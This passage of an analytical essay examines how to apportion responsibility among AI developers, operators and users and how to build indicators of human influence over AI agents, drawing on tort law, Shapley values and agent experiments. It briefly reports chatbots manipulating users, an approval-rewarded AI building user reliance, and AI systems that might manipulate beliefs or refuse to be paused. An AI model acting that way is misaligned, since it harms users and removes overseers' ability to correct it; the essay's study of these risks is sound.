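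When a chatbot manipulates its user, people disagree about whom to hold responsible. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with a neutral chatbot answer and a manipulative one that used tactics such as exaggerated agreement or biased framing. Participants variously held companies and developers, the model itself or the users responsible, and often described the responsibility as shared or unclear. The discount game cannot represent the view that the model itself is responsible, because it divides all the credit among the developer, the operator and the user.

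### How courts divide damages

Courts treat the victim's claim separately from the division among the wrongdoers. Under joint and several liability, the victim can demand the whole sum from any one wrongdoer but cannot collect it twice. Whoever pays can then claim contributions from the others. If one wrongdoer is bankrupt, the others bear the loss. Under several liability, each wrongdoer owes only a share, so the victim bears that risk. Many American states have limited or abolished joint and several liability.

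At the first stage, the amounts each wrongdoer can owe do not have to add up to the damages, and adding wrongdoers does not reduce what any one of them can owe. Efficiency matters only at the second stage, when the wrongdoers divide the damages among themselves. Criminal law has no second stage. As Lagnado and colleagues note, a murderer does not get a shorter sentence just because others took part.

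In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), Samuel Ferey and Pierre Dehez proposed using the Shapley value for the second stage. They considered successive wrongdoers, each of whom adds to a harm that the earlier ones made possible. Suppose a driver injures a pedestrian, causing $60,000 of harm. A surgeon's mistake in treating the injury adds $30,000, and a clinic that mishandles the resulting complication adds another $30,000. The harm the surgeon added depended on both the driver and the surgeon, and the harm the clinic added depended on all three. The Shapley value divides each part of the harm equally among the parties it depended on.

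| Part of the harm | Driver | Surgeon | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident ($60,000) | $60,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Surgery ($30,000) | $15,000 | $15,000 | $0 |
| Complication ($30,000) | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Total ($120,000) | $85,000 | $25,000 | $10,000 |

This division is easy to defend to the people who have to pay. The driver pays at least the $60,000 that the accident alone would have cost. Nobody pays more than the harm that would have been avoided if they had behaved properly, which is $60,000 for the surgeon and $30,000 for the clinic. Additivity also causes no problems here, because the parts of the harm are sums of money, which can be added.

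The defence does not apply to the discount, where the operator would pay a sixth of a loss that it could not have reduced by holding back. The Shapley value works well for successive wrongdoers because everyone who pays for a part of the harm was necessary for that part, which is not true when the harm is overdetermined.

Ferey and Dehez argue that their method agrees with the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Under its volume on apportionment, published in 2000, courts should first divide the damages by causation where they can, then assign shares of responsibility for each part that cannot be divided. Those shares should depend on how strongly each person's conduct is causally connected to the harm and on the nature of that conduct, including whether the person knew of the risk, was indifferent to it or intended the harm.

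Dividing each part equally leaves out the first factor. Dehez and Ferey account for it with weighted Shapley values, which divide each part in proportion to weights for misconduct. If the driver was drunk and is given double weight, the totals become $95,000, $17,500 and $7,500. But someone has to choose that weight, because the formula doesn't determine it. In the discount example, a court could use the same factor to charge the operator and the user different amounts, although their unweighted shares are equal.

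The European Union's new Product Liability Directive leaves it to national law to determine what companies liable for the same damage can claim from one another. The injured person can hold those companies jointly and severally liable. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce a company's liability to the victim, but the victim's own fault can. The Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, including software and AI systems. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a seller could not use it to recover money lost through a forbidden discount.

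### What agreement can show

People's ratings are the right test of a measure meant to describe how they assign responsibility. The degree of responsibility fits them better than the but-for test does, but it needs a term for how much the group depended on each person. The ratings are much less relevant to a measure of power, since a vote like Luxembourg's can be powerless even if everyone involved thinks it matters.

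Moral responsibility is harder, because considered judgements about cases are part of the evidence for any theory of it. But some judgements in these experiments are poor evidence. There seems to be no moral reason to treat a user as half as much of a cause because a story describes the AI as two components. Changing a formula to reproduce this effect would improve its fit to the data but make it a worse guide to what the user deserves.

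Legal verdicts also depend on factors that a causal measure leaves out. Lagnado and colleagues describe a siege in London in which three police marksmen each gave an armed man a wound that would have killed him on its own. Each marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1/3 for the death. The inquest found that they had fired lawfully, in reasonable defence of themselves or others. That finding is consistent with the 1/3, because the inquest accepted that the shots killed him. Similarly, joint and several liability protects victims against bankrupt defendants, so a court can order one company to pay all the damages without finding that it caused all the harm.

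Standards for AI systems can also depart from causal difference in order to shape future conduct. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider an AI that should pass uncertain cases to a human reviewer. If it fails to do so and makes a mistake, they assign responsibility to the AI and to whoever designed the mechanism for passing cases on, even if the reviewer would have made the same mistake, because they want AI systems to act as if human review might help.

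A match with a court's verdict is informative only if the analyst fixed the players, the baseline and the weights before seeing that verdict. An analyst who already knows that a court charged the driver $95,000 can find weights that produce that figure, and would have found other weights if the court had chosen $90,000.

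## What an indicator of human influence over AI agents should track

An indicator of human influence over AI agents is meant to show people whether they are losing that influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that they could lose it without any AI system seizing power. Economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they cannot function without human work. If AI systems take over that work, people lose the leverage it gives them, and their votes and purchases may count for less too. The loss could be hard to notice, because citizens could still vote and politicians could still pass laws while AI systems drafted and interpreted those laws.

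Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics for each system:

- Economy: AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make; and how much AI systems spend without supervision.
- Culture: the proportion of widely consumed content that people create, and how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems are.
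- Politics: the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can understand it; the role of AI in courts, policy and security; and how far democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes.

Most of these metrics measure how much AI systems do rather than how little influence people have. Suppose one company's agents make 90 percent of its purchases, under instructions that its managers can change at any time. Another company's managers approve every purchase without reading it. The first company's managers may well have more control over spending. Only the metric for democratic mechanisms directly measures whether outcomes respond to people's choices. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open question how to distinguish AI that extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence.

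Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that their scenario underestimates people's ability to organise and push back. But people can push back only against a loss they notice, so his objection is also a reason to want an indicator.

### Four tests

For AI agents, a useful indicator should pass four tests:

- It falls when human choices stop mattering to what agents do.
- Its values are comparable over time and between systems.
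- It stays the same when an analyst relabels the same contributions.
- Researchers can measure it by running agents again with changed inputs.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, sets partly similar conditions for measuring power between a person and an AI that only gives advice. One is that the measure must track the ability to change outcomes, not how good the available outcomes are. For example, a customer who always gets a good price from an agent that ignores her has no influence over it.

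In the discount example, suppose the developer's default always permits the discount, and operators and users decide independently whether to ask for it. Operators ask in 50 percent of conversations one year and 90 percent the next. A user's effect is the probability of a discount if the user asks, minus the probability if the user doesn't. This effect falls from 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

| Measure for the user | Operators ask in 50% | Operators ask in 90% | Best use |
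|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley share | 1/6 | 1/6 | Dividing a fixed payment or bill |
| Effect under observed behaviour | 0.5 | 0.1 | Predicting what a different choice would change |
| Power to prevent | 1/3 | 1/3 | Comparing rules by who can block an outcome |
| Degree of responsibility, if all three contribute | 1/2 | 1/2 | Accounting for an event with surplus causes |
| Blameworthiness, if holding back is free | 0.5 | 0.1 if the user knows the new rate, 0.5 if not | Judging what the user knowingly risked |

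The Shapley share and the power to prevent stay the same because the rule is the same. The degree of responsibility also depends on who acted, but it has the same value for every discount to which all three parties contributed. Blameworthiness equals the effect here only if the user's beliefs are up to date. A user who hasn't heard about the operators' new habits still has a blameworthiness of 0.5. That is reasonable for judging the user, but blameworthiness would make a poor warning because it stays at 0.5 even though the user has lost influence.

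An analyst could calculate the power to prevent using the observed frequencies. If users ask half the time, the power to prevent falls from 1/3 to about 0.05, the fraction of discounts that would disappear if no user asked. This measure would then pass the first test, but only because it would now measure effects under observed behaviour.

### Joint effects

Users lost influence to operators, so the fall to 0.1 does not show that people as a whole have lost influence over the agent. Users would also have an effect of 0.1 on a different agent that grants discounts in 90 percent of conversations without any request, even though its operators never mention them. In that case, the agent's own tendency causes the low figure.

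Researchers have to change both human inputs together to distinguish the two agents. The first agent always grants the discount if both the operator and the user ask, and never if neither does, so the requests' joint effect is 1. The second agent also always grants it if both ask, but grants it with probability 0.9 if neither does, so the joint effect is 0.1.

Testing one party at a time can miss human influence completely. With the original discount, the operator and the user each had an effect of 0 but a joint effect of 1. Jedlička's objection concerns this sort of influence, which people have only if they act together.

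Researchers could test every group that three parties can form, because there are only seven, but thirty parties can form more than a billion. Researchers would then have to select groups that could plausibly act together, such as all the users of an agent or all the operators in an industry. Their selection affects which groups they have results for, but not the result for any one group. For example, the effect of all users stays the same if researchers divide the operators into new groups. It also stays the same if they list a user's message as five separate instructions, provided that they still replace the whole message.

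Shares rescaled to add up to one fail the first test. Suppose an agent's probability of granting the discount without anyone's permission or request rises from 0 to 0.9 and then to 0.99, and the human contributions account for the remainder in the same pattern as before. The user's Shapley value falls from 1/6 to 1/60 and then to 1/600. But dividing each value by the total gives the developer, operator and user 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 every time. These shares show only how the humans' influence is divided among them, so they stay the same even when that influence has almost disappeared. If the agent would act the same without any of the humans, the total is 0 and the shares are undefined.

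The total of the shares is informative because, by the efficiency property, it equals v(all) − v(none), the joint effect of everyone's contributions. Measuring it requires only two sets of runs and no Shapley formula. However, it can miss influence when people want opposite things. If a user requests a discount and the operator forbids it, the agent gives no discount, just as if neither had said anything. The total is 0, although the user would have got the discount without the operator's ban. An indicator should therefore also compare outcomes under other combinations of human inputs.

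### Payment and accountability

Individual effects don't help an authority that has to divide a fixed bill. When both parties always ask, each has an effect of 0, so the authority would have nobody to charge for the requests. Shapley shares avoid this because they add up to the bill. Keeping the same shares from year to year can even be an advantage, because the parties can agree on them in advance.

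The degree of responsibility could instead be used to detect when a behaviour is becoming harder for any one party to stop. The sign would be a rise in k, the number of other changes needed to make a party critical.

Accountability requires someone to answer for an error even if no single choice would have prevented it. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin object that Shapley-based blame can fall most heavily on whoever contributes most to a task. Under their rules, if an AI passes an uncertain case to a human reviewer and the reviewer gets it wrong, the reviewer is responsible. With such rules, people know in advance what they must check. But the rules cannot also serve as the indicator of human influence, because a company can keep naming a responsible reviewer after the reviewer has stopped affecting the decisions.

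### Reviewers who only approve

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, built a measure to expose such cases. It uses entropy, H, which is the uncertainty about a variable in bits. For an outcome Z and everything the automated system contributes, Y, the human's responsibility is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Human influence can be measured as the fraction of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know what the AI agent did. Suppose a sales agent recommends granting half of all discount requests and refusing the rest, and a manager makes the final decision. If she agrees with 90 percent of its recommendations to grant and 90 percent of its recommendations to refuse, her influence by this measure is 0.47. If she agrees with 99 percent of each, it is 0.08.

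Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a weapon system in which a machine classifies objects as targets or non-targets and a human decides whether to fire. They assumed that the human combines the machine's classification with independent observations in the best possible way. If the machine was more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects, the human's responsibility fell below 20 percent, even though the human made the final decision. The human's responsibility was the same whether the system needed approval to fire or fired unless the human vetoed it. It was higher when the human and the designers disagreed about how serious mistakes were, because the human then had reason to rely less on the machine. Douer and Meyer conclude that demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

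The ResQu measure reveals a problem with measuring effects. Reversing the manager's decision always changes the outcome, so her effect is 1 however thoughtlessly she approves. But the ResQu measure shows how poorly the agent's recommendation predicts her decision, which is not always a sign of human judgement. Its value is 1 for a manager who decides by tossing a coin and 0 for one who always does the opposite of what the agent recommends.

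A better test would change what the manager wants or knows. Researchers could give some managers a good reason to refuse discounts and others a good reason to grant them, then compare the results. If both groups approve the same recommendations, the managers' aims have no effect on the outcome, even though each manager could have refused.

Douer and Meyer's later work moves from predicted averages to actual behaviour. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), they ask whether a model of ideal decisions also predicts what people do. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), they apply the entropy formula to records of past decisions. They warn that this requires stable behaviour, so the average can be misleading for a period in which people are still learning to use a system. This is a serious limitation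 for an indicator meant to detect change, although an analyst could calculate separate averages for shorter stable periods.

The measure of responsibility for a single event compares the person's final estimate of the situation with the estimate that the system's information alone would support and the estimate that the person's own information alone would support. The closer the final estimate is to the system's, the lower the person's responsibility. A separate score for how reasonable the person's action was equals e^(U − U*), where U is the action's expected utility and U* is that of the best action. An action one unit worse than the best scores about 0.37. If the analyst measures utility in units a tenth as large, the same action scores almost 0, so scores are comparable only when utility is measured on the same scale.

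*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) uses a related ratio for texts. If a text has a probability of 1/1,024 without the human's input and 1/4 with it, the input accounts for 8 of its 10 bits of information, and the human contribution is 0.8. This makes sense for an essay, which an AI is very unlikely to produce unprompted. The ratio has the same defect as a rescaled share when it is applied to the discount. If asking makes the discount certain, the user's contribution is 1 whether the discount would otherwise have happened 50 or 90 percent of the time.

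### Instructions and models

Experiments have begun to measure how much people's instructions and the underlying model each determine what AI systems do. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked twelve models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle. They ran ten versions of the prompt 100 times on each model.

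| Source of variation | Originality of the ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Chance, within one model and prompt | 11% | 34% |

Particular combinations of prompt and model account for the rest. None of the prompts addressed the number of ideas, so the 4 percent does not show that users can't control it. Asking for exactly five ideas would presumably have had a large effect. A share of variation depends on which instructions and models the researchers included, so it fails the test of comparability unless they keep the set fixed.

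Chance can also make a user's wording appear to influence an agent when it doesn't. If an agent grants a discount about half the time whatever the user writes, and researchers run two versions of a prompt 100 times each, the discount rates will differ by at least 10 percentage points about one time in six. With 400 runs each, this happens about one time in 200.

Two experiments with negotiating agents seem to give conflicting results on whether instructions affect outcomes. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 Anthropic employees had agents buy and sell belongings for them. Each agent's instructions came from an interview of less than ten minutes, and nobody could intervene once trading had started. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel and, in two of the runs, randomly gave some people a weaker model. For the same item, Claude Opus 4.5 obtained $2.68 more as a seller and paid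 $2.45 less as a buyer than the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, when the median price was $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

In *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2026), participants wrote prompts for agents that negotiated the price of a used car. They could test their prompts as often as they liked, and they earned more if their agents did better. Differences between the prompts explained 63 percent of the variation in outcomes, and the writers' measured characteristics explained about 17 percent. Better models made little difference. According to Bronevetsky's (2026) summary of Imas's talk, the writer's identity predicted 73 percent. A person's characteristics affect the outcome through the prompt, so these percentages overlap and should not be added.

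The experiments' designs explain part of the disagreement. A short interview gives people less chance to shape an agent than a strategy they can rehearse, and the two experiments compared different models. *Project Deal* also assigned the models at random but not the instructions. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more for the items they sold, almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. Anthropic removed this difference to isolate the effect of bargaining style. But an asking price is also an instruction, so a measure of human influence should include that $6.

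The 63 percent also doesn't show that people got what they wanted. All the participants in the car experiment had the same goal, the best possible price, and their agents achieved it to very different degrees. The outcome depended heavily on how people wrote their instructions, which Imas and colleagues call machine fluency. Measuring whether people can steer an agent requires giving them different goals. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), which analysed a competition with more than 100,000 negotiations, found that warmer agents tended to do better. This is also evidence about which instructions work, but it doesn't show whether agents serve whatever goals people have.

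An agent can also follow its instructions without changing the outcome. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) describes 1,049 games in which one agent asked another for something the other held. The holder's identity explained about half the variation in what was transferred, and the requester's identity explained about 2 percent. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22 and 4 percent. Rewriting the request did not meaningfully change the result. People who send an agent to negotiate could therefore control every word it writes and still have almost no influence over what they receive. Part of the holder's share may come from how strongly each model followed the instructions for holders, so a neutral prompt might reduce that share.

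Compliance is also a poor substitute for effect because an agent can comply with an instruction that changes nothing. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared the written instructions in 268 software projects with 6,541 changes that coding agents made to the code. Agents commonly but not always complied, and compliance varied with the agent and the type of instruction. Some agents might have done the same without being told. If an agent always writes tests, a line telling it to write tests has perfect compliance and no effect, and the only way to find this out is to run the agent without the line.

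Researchers cannot always rerun a system. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) studied a social network for AI agents, where agents acting by themselves post at regular intervals and human prompts interrupt that rhythm. Post timing can therefore help separate the two kinds of activity. But it cannot measure how much people influence the regular posts, because an agent can post on schedule while carrying out its owner's detailed instructions.

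People's impressions cannot replace such tests. Participants in *Project Deal* rated deals by the stronger and weaker models as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker model in another, 11 preferred their results from the weaker model.

### Influence without understanding

A person can influence an agent without knowing how it works, as most drivers control their cars without understanding the engine. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) hold that, for society as a whole, meaningful agency requires the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements, but not an understanding of every component or supervision of every action.

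Influence is much less useful if people cannot predict its direction. In an experiment described earlier, telling one language model to pretend to be a math expert made it worse at a simple sum. If an agent's behaviour changed unpredictably with every rewording, it would depend heavily on its users' words but hardly at all on their wishes. To measure the effect of users' wishes, researchers can ask some users to obtain a discount and others to prevent one, let them write their own instructions, and subtract the discount rate in the second group from the rate in the first. If rewording changes the results only at random, the difference will be close to 0.

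An indicator should track more than one outcome, because an agent may obey users about prices and ignore them about everything else. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) treats human power more broadly, as the ability to attain a wide variety of goals. An indicator could approximate this by testing many goals and publishing the results for each. *A Fair Objective* proposes having AI systems increase such a measure themselves, and acknowledges that they might then manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to be paused. If only human observers use the measure, it gives agents no incentive to do either.

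Influence can also shrink while people use an agent, so testing it once before release is not enough. Oberman models this with a number ε, the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the AI's advice:

ε in the next round = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

η is how strongly the messages build reliance, and δ is how quickly it fades. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0, someone who starts out fully independent follows the advice in 65 percent of cases after ten rounds. Their own plans determine only 35 percent of what they do, although they remain free to ignore every message. In one of Oberman's examples, an AI rewarded for approval has no reason to build reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen, so a test using fifteen-round sessions would miss the change.

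### Influence that nobody can take back

An indicator should count people's current ability to change an agent rather than the past decisions that shaped its training. A developer's training decisions may explain nearly everything an agent does, so an indicator that counted them could stay high long after everyone had lost the ability to change the agent. For example, a company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot recall the copies that other people run. The company's training still shapes what those copies do, but the company has no current effect on them. The people who run the copies may be able to retrain them, and the indicator should count that ability.

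*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control for humanity as a whole as the collective capacity to "set and reset goals", and describes how humanity can lose it through many separate delegations, each of which may be reasonable. Researchers can test resetting on individual agents by giving an agent a goal, letting it work for a while, and then having the responsible person replace the goal. They can measure how often and how quickly the agent's behaviour follows the new one. The same test can cover agents that have passed parts of the task to other agents, which might keep pursuing the old goal after the first agent has dropped it.

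An agent may follow every new instruction only because of someone else's choice, so its observed behaviour partly reflects how the other parties happen to act now. Oberman instead measures a person's power by what they can guarantee whatever the AI says, because power that depends on another's goodwill is insecure even if the other party never withdraws it. In the discount example, a user whose requests always succeed, and who would get nothing without asking, has an observed effect of 1. Oberman's approach gives a different result, because the user cannot guarantee even one discount when the developer can change the default overnight.
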